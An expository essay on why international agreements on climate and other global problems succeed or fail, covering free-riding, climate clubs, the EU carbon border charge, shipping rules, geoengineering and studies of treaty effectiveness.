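The usual explanation for the weakness of these agreements is that each country waits for others to pay. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that climate policy instead depends mainly on a struggle inside each country between people who would lose from it, such as coal companies and their workers, and people who would gain. In their view, governments act when the second group is stronger, whatever other countries do.

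If fear of free-riders drove policy, they reason, governments should act when others act and stop when others stop. Governments have not followed that pattern. Finland and Sweden taxed carbon around 1990, before there was any climate treaty. The EU, Japan and Canada all ratified Kyoto in 2002, the year after the United States rejected it. Big policy changes have tended to follow elections. A Liberal government took Canada into Kyoto, and a Conservative one with strong support in oil-producing Alberta took it out. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later under a new government. The United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement depending on who was president.

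Aklin and Mildenberger argue that much of the evidence for free-riding fits domestic conflict just as well, though they do not claim to have disproved free-riding. For instance, when American senators voted in 1997 against a treaty that exempted China, they may have been worried about China, or they may have wanted to protect American coal and oil and used China as a more respectable reason.

Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* (2023) that the theory does not make the prediction Aklin and Mildenberger tested. A free-rider in the ten-state example limits its own effort regardless of what the others do, so the fact that the EU and Japan carried on without the United States does not contradict the theory. The theory predicts that every country will do less than would be best for all of them together, as has happened.

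This reply weakens the historical evidence against free-riding, but it also shows how little that evidence can prove, because a country that does too little may be free-riding or may simply have a powerful fossil-fuel industry. Surveys are slightly more informative. *Commitment Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer, 2019) found that support for the agreement hardly changed when people in the United States and China were told that other countries were failing to meet their promises. But *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve, 2013) found that people in four rich countries were more willing to back a treaty if more countries took part, though the cost to their own household mattered more.

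The two explanations also work together, because free-riding makes the supporters of climate policy weaker in every country than they would be if the benefits stayed at home. Suppose a cut in emissions costs a country's coal industry 9 and brings ten countries, including its own, a benefit of 2 each. Suppose also that the industry's lobbying makes politicians count its losses double. They would reject the cut, because they would weigh a loss of 18 against a gain of 2. If their own voters received the whole benefit of 20, they would accept it despite the lobbying.

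If cheaper technology lowers the cost of the cut to 1.5, the country gains by making it even if no other country does, so free-riding is no longer an obstacle. But politicians who count the loss double still see a cost of 3 against a benefit of 2. As clean energy becomes the cheaper choice more often, Aklin and Mildenberger's account explains more of the failure to cut emissions. The Australian climate scientist Bill Hare told the Associated Press that the US government is trying to block renewable energy while subsidising coal. A government would have reason to obstruct cheap power if it wanted to protect the coal industry, but not if it merely wanted to free-ride.

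Their account fits the dispute over climate finance less well. In Antalya, developing countries again complained that rich ones offered too little, and the conference could not decide on a proposed target of $120 billion for adapting to climate change. Such payments cost taxpayers in the donor countries but do not threaten any country's coal industry, and each donor would prefer the others to pay.

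## Ways of changing the incentives to cut emissions

A government that gains little from its own emissions cuts and faces a powerful coal industry at home won't do much more just because other governments ask it to at a conference. It might do more if staying out of an agreement cost it money, or if clean energy became the cheaper choice. A narrower agreement that required less, or fear of a climate tipping point, could also change its incentives.

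### A club with a tariff on outsiders

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimates that if each country charged its polluters only for the damage their emissions do at home, the average carbon price would be about 12 percent of the level best for the world. Like Barrett, he finds that voluntary treaties raise the price only slightly.

Nordhaus proposes a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 a tonne, and put a small tariff, perhaps 2 percent, on everything they import from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods, because it is meant to make countries join. Nordhaus argues that members would gain from imposing it. When a large group of buyers taxes imports, foreign sellers have to lower their prices to keep their customers, so they bear part of the tax. The tariff would then avoid a problem Barrett found with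 most punishments, which is that they also hurt the countries that impose them.

By Nordhaus's figures, if every other region joined and the United States stayed out, the United States would emit about 800 million tonnes more a year than as a member, and the tariff would cost it $10 billion a year. It bears about $4 of the $25 of damage that Nordhaus assumes each tonne does worldwide. If the cost of cutting emissions rises steadily from $4 to $25 a tonne, the average is $14.50, so each extra tonne it cuts as a member costs it, on average, $10.50 more than the damage it avoids. For 800 million tonnes that comes to $8.4 billion a year, which is less than the tariff, so the United States does better by joining.

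If both the damage and the target price doubled, the country would have to cut twice as many extra tonnes, each at twice the net cost. The total would be about $34 billion, and a 2 percent tariff would no longer be enough. Nordhaus finds that fairly low tariffs bring high participation as long as the target price is no more than $50. That is about a quarter of the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of the damage, $190, so even a successful club might cut emissions much less than it should.

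The main objection is that outsiders may retaliate. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation, but the countries most likely to retaliate would have to accept that amendment. In 2025 the United States put tariffs of at least 10 percent on most of its trading partners, for reasons unrelated to the climate, and many of them negotiated instead of retaliating. A powerful bloc can therefore impose a penalty without starting a full trade war, but a 2 percent tariff would hardly stand out among the others. The model also assumes that governments maximise national income. It would take a stiffer penalty to persuade a government that gives extra weight to its coal industry's losses.

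A club could also be unfair to countries that did little to cause the problem. Nordhaus would exempt poor countries until they reached middle income. The World Bank already classifies India as middle income, although India's emissions per person are less than half the world average.

### Europe's charge at the border

Nobody has set up such a club. The nearest equivalent is the European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism, whose full phase began in January 2026. European factories must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Importers must now buy certificates at the same price for the emissions from making the steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity they bring in. The price was €75.28 a tonne in the second quarter of 2026, according to EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price* (2026).

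At that price, the full charge on a tonne of steel whose production emitted two tonnes of carbon dioxide would be about €150. If the producer had paid €20 for each tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the charge would fall by €40. A foreign government that prices carbon therefore keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. The charge starts low because the EU still gives its own factories many free permits and importers get a matching discount. It reaches its full level in 2034.

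Importers have not yet had to buy certificates to cover the charge. *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026) reports that sales begin in February 2027 and that importers have until the end of that September to surrender certificates for their 2026 imports. So far there is evidence of how governments have reacted to the charge, but little about its effect on emissions.

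Some countries have moved towards pricing carbon. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. In November 2026 the EU published its rules for deducting carbon prices paid abroad, which explicitly include Turkey's new trading system (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). India and South Africa have instead objected that Europe is imposing its own carbon price on poorer countries without their consent, which led to a dispute at the 2025 climate conference in Brazil (Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, 2026, *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*). Small Indian steel exporters face new costs and weaker European demand, according to Das (2026, *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*).

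The EU's carbon border charge may do little to change how China makes its steel. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, published by the Brussels climate group Sandbag, estimates that the charge on Chinese goods would come to €1,385 million a year by 2034 if their carbon intensity were average. But the flat steel that the charge covers is only 0.8 percent of what China produces. If Chinese firms sent Europe their cleanest goods and sold the rest elsewhere, the bill would fall to €303 million, and the firms would come out €147 million ahead because European prices are likely to rise. China's total emissions would not have to fall. Nordhaus had warned that charges based on carbon content do little to make countries join, since most emissions come from things that never cross a border.

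However, the EU designed the charge mainly to stop production from moving abroad, as it may have done under Kyoto. If that works, European governments can raise their own carbon price with less opposition from industry. On 1 December 2026 negotiators agreed that from 2028 the charge would also cover 417 products made largely of steel and aluminium. This would raise the annual value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) notes that the deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances". Exporting countries and European importers will presumably ask for them.

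### Learning curves and who pays for them

The cost of many manufactured goods falls by roughly the same percentage each time the total quantity ever made doubles. This relationship is called a learning curve. For solar panels the fall is about 20 percent per doubling, so after n doublings the cost is

C = C₀ × 0.8ⁿ

where C₀ is the cost at the start. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much production, bring the cost down to 11 percent of what it was.

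Suppose the world has built one gigawatt of a clean technology and the next gigawatt costs 100, while a coal plant that does the same job costs 50. The clean plant's cost falls to 80 when the world has built two gigawatts, 64 at four, 51 at eight and 41 at sixteen. Until shortly after the eighth gigawatt, somebody has to pay the extra cost of the clean plants, which adds up to about 107. After that, every country saves money by choosing the clean plant, including countries that paid none of the extra cost.

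Solar panels cost more than $100 a watt in 1976 and less than 40 cents in 2019, adjusted for inflation. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik found in *Re-examining Rates of Lithium-Ion Battery Technology Improvement and Cost Decline* (2021) that battery cells became about 97 percent cheaper between 1991 and 2018. Satellite makers were among the first to buy solar cells, because they needed electricity in space at almost any price. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels on a large scale in 1994. A German law of 2000 guaranteed owners of new panels about 51 cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price, and households paid for it through their electricity bills. Batteries needed less public money at first, because buyers of camcorders, phones and laptops were willing to pay for them.

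Paying for the early stages is a global public good, but it is much easier to supply than lower emissions because one or two countries can bring costs down even if the others free-ride. If ten states would each later save 20 by using the technology in the example, together they would save 200 for a bill of 107. No state would pay 107 to save 20, but one that also expected to earn 100 from a new export industry would gain 13 overall. Germany hoped to build such an industry, though most of it ended up in China.

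It is uncertain how much of the fall in costs a subsidy can bring about, because rising production is both a cause and a result of falling costs. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer tried to separate the two effects in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) by studying American weapons production in the Second World War, when the government ordered what it needed whatever the price. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to progress that came with time, regardless of how much was produced. Some technologies do not get cheaper at all. France's nuclear reactors, for example, became more expensive as it built more of them.

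Where clean technology is cheaper, it removes the collective-action problem and the need for a treaty or penalty. But new solar farms have to compete with old coal plants that are already paid for, whose owners need only cover fuel and upkeep. Cheap clean electricity also does little to cut emissions from cattle, cleared forests or the limestone used to make cement.

Taking carbon dioxide out of the air brings back the full free-rider problem. Removing the 320 billion tonnes that UNEP's best remaining path requires would cost $32 trillion at $100 a tonne. Experience with the technology could lower that price, but the country that pays would still get only a small part of the benefit.

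### Known and unknown danger points

Most of the models so far assume that each extra tonne of emissions does a little more harm. If disaster instead struck at a known threshold, a single country's cuts could decide whether everyone avoided it.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this with German students in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). Each member of a group of six received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. The group's target was €120, or €20 each. If the group fell short, all six faced a known chance of losing their remaining money. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

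| Chance of losing everything | Average kept by someone who pays nothing, if the group fails | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A student who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20, so reaching the target was clearly worthwhile only when the risk was 90 percent. Even then, half of the groups failed. The failed groups came close, collecting €113 on average. The players could not talk to one another, and too many waited in the early rounds for others to pay.

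In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg let players in groups of ten propose a target and make non-binding pledges before deciding how much to contribute. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the rest €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each player in the group 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

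An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine players gave their shares, a player who gave nothing would save €6 but cause a loss of €15. Nobody would want to do that, so the only difficulty was trusting the others to contribute. Knowing the threshold turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 reached it. Half of the 20 groups did not know exactly how large the loss would be, but this made little difference.

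Another 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This made a chip worth 20 cents to the player who gave it, 15 cents from the lower risk and the usual 5 cents, but it would have cost most players €1. The same chip was worth €2 to the whole group. The players would therefore have been best off if they had all given everything they could, but each did better by holding back. Sixteen of the groups gave so little that disaster was certain, and the other four had at best a one-in-five chance of avoiding it.

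Real tipping points resemble the second game. *Exceeding 1.5°C Global Warming Could Trigger Multiple Climate Tipping Points* (2022) estimates that the Greenland ice sheet begins to collapse irreversibly between 0.8 and 3°C of warming. Today's warming is within that range, so the world may have passed the threshold or may still be far from it. Research could narrow the range, and in a 2014 follow-up experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, many groups cooperated again when the range was small enough. But the ice would take centuries or longer to melt, and a government that discounts the future has little reason to fear a loss so far away, even if it knows exactly where the threshold is. The Paris Agreement's limits of 1.5 and 2°C are political choices, and no sudden disaster is known to begin at either.

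### The shipping agreement

Governments could also make a smaller agreement, covering one industry or a few countries. China, the United States, India and the EU produce just over half of the world's emissions, so an agreement among those four could in principle achieve a great deal, if the US government were willing to join. The Kigali Amendment shows that an agreement on one family of gases can attract most countries. Shipping, which produces about 3 percent of global emissions, also looked promising. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN body, already sets pollution rules for ships, and ports can check any ship that calls, so owners can't escape the rules by registering a ship in a country that rejects them. The shipowners' main association wanted a single global rule, because separate regional charges could make owners pay more than once for the same emissions.

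In April 2025 the IMO's members approved the Net-Zero Framework. UN Geneva's *Countries reach historic deal to cut shipping emissions* (2025) describes a fuel standard that would get stricter every year. Ships above the limit would have to buy "remedial units", and ships with almost no emissions would earn a reward. The money would also have helped developing countries clean up their fleets.

The plan still needed formal adoption. Before the meeting in October 2025, the United States threatened trade and port restrictions against countries that supported the plan, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*. Climate clubs also rely on trade penalties, but the United States used the threat of them to keep countries out of an agreement. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year (Mongabay's *Nations delay vote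 on shipping decarbonization rules after fierce US resistance* (2025)).

At a meeting in the spring of 2026, 55 countries spoke for the framework and 51 for reopening or weakening it (Schandert 2026, *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*). Adoption requires a two-thirds majority (Dialogue Earth, *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates*), so the framework would have fallen 16 votes short if those 106 countries had voted the way they spoke.

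Members met again in London from 30 November to 4 December but did not vote on it. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) relays a report that an American official had again threatened sanctions, this time on ships and cargo from states that supported it. The meeting produced a three-page outline for a new legal text. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended not forcing a vote by saying that a split would make the rules harder to carry out later.

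The outline is weaker than the original plan. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces two sets of emission limits with a single one that would split in two at an unspecified date, and does not yet specify the numbers. Companies that miss their targets could invest in clean shipping projects and earn a return, instead of paying into a fund as the original plan would have required. Ships would have to comply from 2030 at the earliest. Talks resume in spring 2027, and members could reconsider adoption that October.

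The shipping agreement affected fewer companies than a general climate treaty would, shipowners were willing to accept it, and ports could enforce its rules. A few oil producers and one very large trading power were still able to obstruct it. A smaller agreement is easier to design, but the dispute may spread beyond the industry if opponents fight it as a precedent for carbon prices elsewhere.

### Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight

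A single country could offset some warming by using aircraft to spread a haze in the stratosphere that reflects sunlight. The volcano Pinatubo in the Philippines created such a haze in 1991, when it threw millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. Wake Smith's *The Cost of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection through 2100* (2020) estimates that doing this with aircraft would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. Any large economy could afford that, and a country that suffered badly from heat might find it worth paying even if no other country helped.

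In these terms, cooling is a single-best-effort good like deflecting an asteroid, except that countries would disagree about how much they wanted. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" problem in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015). Suppose nine of ten states want half a degree of cooling and the tenth wants a degree and a half. The tenth can pay for the extra degree itself, and the other nine have to live with the result. The most eager country therefore sets the amount of cooling, whereas total emissions cuts are held back by the least willing countries. States would need an agreement on restraint that covered every country able to start cooling.

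Too much cooling could do damage. The haze could shift rainfall, including the monsoons that farmers in Asia and Africa depend on, and sulphur particles would slow the recovery of the ozone layer. The haze would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. If the flights stopped suddenly while carbon dioxide was still high, much of the warming that the haze had offset would return within a decade or two. The prospect of cheap cooling could also make governments even less willing to cut emissions.

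Joshua Horton argued in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism* (2011) that a country is less likely to try geoengineering alone than the low price suggests. The aircraft would have to keep flying for decades in full view of other governments, which could impose sanctions or threaten force. That would probably deter a small country, but it is less likely to deter a great power or a group of hot countries that had lost patience with everyone else's emissions. In 2010 the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to refrain from large-scale climate engineering, but the request isn't binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

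## What separates the contained problems from the rest

Governments have tried many of the ozone treaty's methods on climate change, including scientific assessments, money for poorer countries and regular meetings to tighten commitments. The results have been much weaker. The table compares climate change with the other cases. The problems in the first five rows are contained, at least for now.

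| Case | States that had to act | Did leading states gain by acting alone? | Substitute or remedy | Detecting a breach | Who enforced | Likely result without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | A few big producers, then everyone | Yes | Affordable, and cheaper over time | About six years for illegal CFC-11 | Members, through a trade ban | Some cuts, but still a large loss of ozone |
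| Non-use of nuclear weapons | Nine | Yes against nuclear rivals, less clearly against others | Conventional weapons | Immediate | Rivals and world opinion | The same, as no agreement required restraint |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | About 30 that considered a bomb | Yes, the United States gained by restraining others | An ally's protection | Often years | Mainly the United States | More nuclear states, but nobody knows how many |
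| Population growth | Each fast-growing country | Yes | Cheap contraceptives | Not relevant | National governments | A slower fall in births |
| Smallpox | Every infected country | Yes | A cheap, heat-resistant vaccine | Easy once searchers looked for the rash | Nobody, though donors paid and WHO checked | Smallpox still present in some countries |
| Whaling before 1982 | A few whaling countries | No | Vegetable oil, eventually | 45 years for the Soviet catch | Nobody | Much the same collapse |
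| Biological weapons | Every country able to make them | The United States did, but the Soviet government evidently disagreed | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | 17 years until Russia admitted it | Nobody | American disarmament and a Soviet programme |
| Climate change | Big emitters, then nearly everyone | Not until recently, if at all | Expensive until the 2010s, now often cheap for electricity | Fairly easy for fossil fuels | Nobody | Somewhat higher emissions |

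The last column is the least certain, because it describes events that did not happen. The third column shows the clearest pattern. In all five contained cases, at least one leading state had good reason to act whatever the others did. Ease of detection separates the cases much less clearly. Governments can estimate one another's fossil-fuel emissions quite accurately, while several countries hid nuclear programmes for years.

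### Four explanations and their hardest cases

Barrett argues in his chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006) that the supply of global public goods depends on the nature of the good, the countries that want it, and the institutions they set up. He describes the greatest successes so far, including smallpox and ozone, as "relatively easy". Other writers give more weight to technology or to norms.

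The best evidence that treaty design matters is the contrast between the Montreal and Kyoto protocols. Both tried to limit gases that mix through the whole atmosphere, and both asked less of poor countries, but only Montreal restricted trade with countries that had not joined. But treaty design cannot explain the non-use of nuclear weapons, which no treaty required. Barrett includes the prevention of nuclear war among the world's successes in Resources for the Future's *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, where he credits incentives and the ability of international institutions to change them. In the nuclear case, the incentives mattered more than the institutions. Whaling is also hard to explain by treaty design, because the convention let members opt out both when it was failing and when it worked better, after demand for whale products had fallen.

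The explanation that best fits the table is the interests of powerful states, but it leaves much of the smallpox case unexplained. The smallpox campaign nearly ran out of money even though the United States stood to gain about fifty times the whole international cost. That gain was also certain to come soon after success, unlike the benefits of climate policy. A large national gain may therefore not be enough unless somebody inside the government is pressing for it. The World Resources Institute's *Ramping Up Governance of the Global Environmental Commons* recommends building stronger national coalitions of campaigners, politicians and businesses to support environmental agreements. The interests explanation cannot predict outcomes, however, if "interests" means whatever the people in power want, because it then fits every case.

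New technology made it cheaper to give up CFCs and fed far more people than Ehrlich had thought possible. Technology is least able to explain the limited spread of nuclear weapons, because fewer countries started programmes even as more gained the knowledge and money to build a bomb. Technology also tends to need government support. In 1796, Edward Jenner showed that vaccination could prevent smallpox, but WHO's intensified campaign against the disease didn't begin until more than 170 years later.

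Norms seem to have restrained several American presidents who considered using nuclear weapons. By the 1970s the norm against biological weapons was at least as broad, but it did not stop the Soviet programme. A norm is much more effective when others can see who has broken it, and nobody can secretly use a nuclear weapon on a city.

### How the conditions add up

Each explanation has a counterexample partly because one condition can make up for the lack of another. In the ten-state example, acting alone costs a state 9 and brings it 2. Either cheaper technology or a penalty could close that gap by itself, but so could a combination of smaller changes. If technology lowers the cost to 5 and a fund pays 2 of it, the state loses only 1 by acting, so a mild trade restriction or some embarrassment abroad could persuade it to act.

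A government that sees a 5 percent chance of getting caught faces an expected penalty of only 1, even if the full penalty is 20. This is why the lack of inspectors did so much damage to the biological weapons ban but would have mattered little for nuclear non-use.

The ozone treaty combined several such changes, while whaling in the 1950s had none. In climate change, the gap has nearly closed for new power stations in many countries, but not for cement or cattle.

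### The average treaty

Eight cases are too few to show which conditions usually matter. For *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected statistical studies of treaties in every field. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 evaluations that measured a treaty's effects. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 gave enough detail for the researchers to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

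The evaluations measured very different things, such as trade flows and child labour, so the researchers put the results on a common statistical scale before pooling them. They then compared treaties by subject and by design. The study's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that they had planned to look at both subject and enforcement. This makes it less likely that they chose these comparisons after seeing which gave striking results.

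Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Some may have done harm, according to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. By contrast, studies linked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was not about children, to a large fall in child labour.

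Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. The study counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. One likely reason is that countries can withhold the benefits of trade from a country that cheats, but not the benefits of a stable climate. However, Barrett notes in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume that the usual penalty for breaking trade rules is another trade restriction, so enforcement can increase the protectionism it is meant to prevent.

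The link between enforcement and success does not prove that adding a penalty to a weak treaty would make it work. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. Including a penalty in a treaty also doesn't ensure that governments expect to face it. Canada escaped the Kyoto Protocol's penalty by withdrawing.

Treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to have larger effects, perhaps because reaching consensus among many countries weakens the text. This fits Olson's argument about group size, though Poirier and Hoffman call the pattern only suggestive. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. The researchers suggest that negotiations may change governments' behaviour through contact and public attention before the treaty binds them. Alternatively, governments may sign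 once they have already decided to change.

### What experts on environmental treaties found

Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, reached a more favourable conclusion. A regime here means a treaty and the rules and bodies that have grown up around it. They compared a database of 14 regimes with another of 23. Both include ozone and whaling, while the smaller also includes nuclear proliferation and the larger includes climate change.

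Researchers divided each regime into parts and periods, which gave 37 usable cases in the first database and 92 in the second. Experts then rated such things as how far governments had changed their behaviour, how much the problem had improved, and how much of the improvement the regime had caused. Two experts independently coded most cases in the second database.

In the larger database, compliance scored 0.79 and improvement in the problem scored 0.63, on a scale where 0 means every case received the lowest rating and 1 means every case received the highest. The smaller database compared the result with the best that the countries could have achieved together, and by this stricter standard problem-solving scored only 0.46. The experts often credited the regimes with improvements. Where a problem had improved considerably under a regime that decided by consensus, they rated the regime's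 influence as very strong in 26 percent of cases and significant in another 44 percent.

Success depended heavily on the problem. In the smaller database, governments had a 95 percent chance of substantially improving their behaviour when a regime with strong institutions dealt with a well-understood problem and countries' interests did not clash much. The chance was 11 percent when a weak regime faced a poorly understood problem and a sharp conflict of interests. All but one of the combinations of conditions that led to high effectiveness in that database included good knowledge of the problem, but such knowledge was not enough on its own, as climate change shows.

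Breitmeier and colleagues also found in the larger database that regimes contributed more to compliance if the states pushing for action were stronger than those resisting it, but only where countries' interests clashed. The correlation was 0.53 where the clash was greatest and −0.14 where interests largely agreed. That may help explain the difference between ozone and climate change, since the United States pushed for strong action on ozone and has often resisted it on climate.

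The results on enforcement were inconclusive. Regimes that threatened penalties did about as well as those that helped members comply through advice and support. Detailed and demanding rules were consistently associated with success, but legally binding rules were associated with smaller contributions to solving the problem, perhaps because governments avoid binding themselves to anything difficult. The study's model predicted improvements in a regime's effectiveness fairly well but missed every decline, so it would do little to help a government tell whether a successful agreement is about to unravel.

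### Why the two sets of findings differ

The disagreement comes largely from different ways of measuring a treaty's effect. The studies that Hoffman's team combined looked for a measurable difference in outcomes. The experts used detailed knowledge of the negotiations and the countries involved to judge what would have happened without the treaty. They could recognise that a treaty had persuaded a government to close a factory, even if too few governments had done the same for the effect to show clearly in the data. But experts who have studied a treaty for years may overestimate its importance.

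Suppose a treaty reduces pollution by 5 percent, and a study can measure the effect only to within 8 percentage points. The study's estimate might range from a 3 percent increase in pollution to a 13 percent reduction, which would not be clear evidence that the treaty worked. Pooling several studies narrows the range, but only if there are enough good ones. Poirier and Hoffman accept that many treaties have failed or lacked rigorous study, which is a weaker claim than their title suggests.

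The two projects also used different standards of success. A government can comply with a whaling quota that is far too high, so a regime can score well on compliance while whale numbers keep falling. The experts rated the regimes lower on solving the problem than on compliance. The projects also covered different agreements. The environmental regimes do not include human rights treaties, which Poirier and Hoffman associate with some of the worst results. This can't fully explain the difference, though, because Hoffman's team found no measurable effect for environmental treaties either.

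The statistical synthesis is the better guide to what an average new treaty is likely to achieve, and it gives little reason to expect much from a treaty without penalties. The expert ratings are more useful for understanding why some agreements do better than others. Neither project is much help with smallpox, population growth or the non-use of nuclear weapons, because governments contained those problems without a treaty of the usual kind.

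### Scale, climate change and nuclear proliferation

Small groups often cooperate by talking to one another and watching who contributes. Political scientists who study large problems have identified four features that make this harder: many participants, long distances between causes and effects, long delays, and complexity. The table shows how these features apply to climate change and nuclear proliferation.

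| | Climate change | Nuclear proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | High: nearly 200 governments and billions of consumers | Low: about 30 governments that considered a bomb and a few dozen supplier countries |
| Distance | High: emissions anywhere cause harm everywhere | Medium: a new arsenal threatens neighbours most, but a nuclear war could harm everyone |
| Delay | High: decades to centuries | Low: a rival may be in danger within a few years |
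| Complexity | High: causes and effects run through the whole economy and climate | Medium: the physics is well known, but governments hide their intentions |

These features make problems harder to solve because they make it harder to hold people responsible. Hardly anyone can trace a particular flood to one country's power stations, and a driver can reasonably think that one car makes no difference. Future generations cannot reward or punish anyone alive today. Nuclear proliferation has fewer of these problems because a secret enrichment plant belongs to a particular government, and its rivals have strong reason to look for it. But the countries involved are still very unequal, and those without the bomb resent a treaty that lets five others keep it.

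A problem's scale does not determine whether it is contained. Ozone depletion also involved the whole world and harm that lasted for decades, and its chemistry was far from obvious. However, people easily understood the danger of skin cancer, and the costs and benefits favoured action. The four features alone would not have predicted that success, so a forecast based on them should also consider costs and benefits.

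The larger a problem is, the more likely people are to need an outside authority's help to cooperate. States have no such authority above them, and creating one is itself a collective-action problem, because every country would benefit from its work but would prefer the others to pay for it and submit to it. International bodies therefore tend to do only part of what such an authority would do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, reduces uncertainty, and nuclear inspectors can report violations, but neither can punish anyone.

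Cutting emissions requires more of governments than forgoing nuclear weapons, even after they have agreed to do it. A government that decides against a nuclear weapon can usually close the programme itself. One that promises to cut emissions has to change what power companies, farmers and drivers do, and many of them vote. But these changes may be harder to reverse than a nuclear freeze, which a government can end by restarting its programme, as North Korea did. Once most drivers have electric cars and chargers are everywhere, a government could probably end its subsidies without a return to petrol.

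## How much the precedents prove

Even when people know which conditions helped in the past, they can disagree about how confident to be about the next danger. Optimists conclude from ozone, smallpox and the nuclear record that states can contain global problems. Sceptics reply that a handful of successes proves very little, especially when some were lucky and others nearly failed.

### The case for optimism

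The Montreal Protocol refutes the claim that states can never overcome free-riding without a world government, however many other treaties have failed. But few careful sceptics go that far. In Barrett's models, for instance, states can cooperate fully when the gains are small or when a trade ban makes it costly to stay out.

Confident pessimists also have a poor record. Snow thought nuclear war within ten years was a mathematical certainty unless the nuclear powers cut their arsenals. The arsenals kept growing until 1986, but nobody used them in war. Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, which didn't happen either. Kennedy's fear of up to 25 nuclear powers is a weaker example, because a warning can turn out wrong by persuading people to act.

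Governments have also learned from experience. The parties to the Montreal Protocol replaced a 50 percent cut with a phase-out, and the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote stricter inspection rules after missing Iraq's secret nuclear programme. But governments can also lose earlier gains. New START expired without a replacement, and the Paris Agreement lacks even the weak penalty in the Kyoto Protocol.

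The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general argument in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential catastrophes, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He thinks the greatest dangers now come from people rather than asteroids or volcanoes, so people can also reduce them. He still puts the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six.

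### Technologies that nobody built

The list of precedents grows much longer if it includes technologies that people considered but did not pursue. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the researcher Matthijs Maas, describes dozens. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases, though he says many need much more study.

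*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) adds examples of valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, despite having no explicit agreement to refrain. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year. Grace points out that coordination often needs no treaty. For example, hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would look odd.

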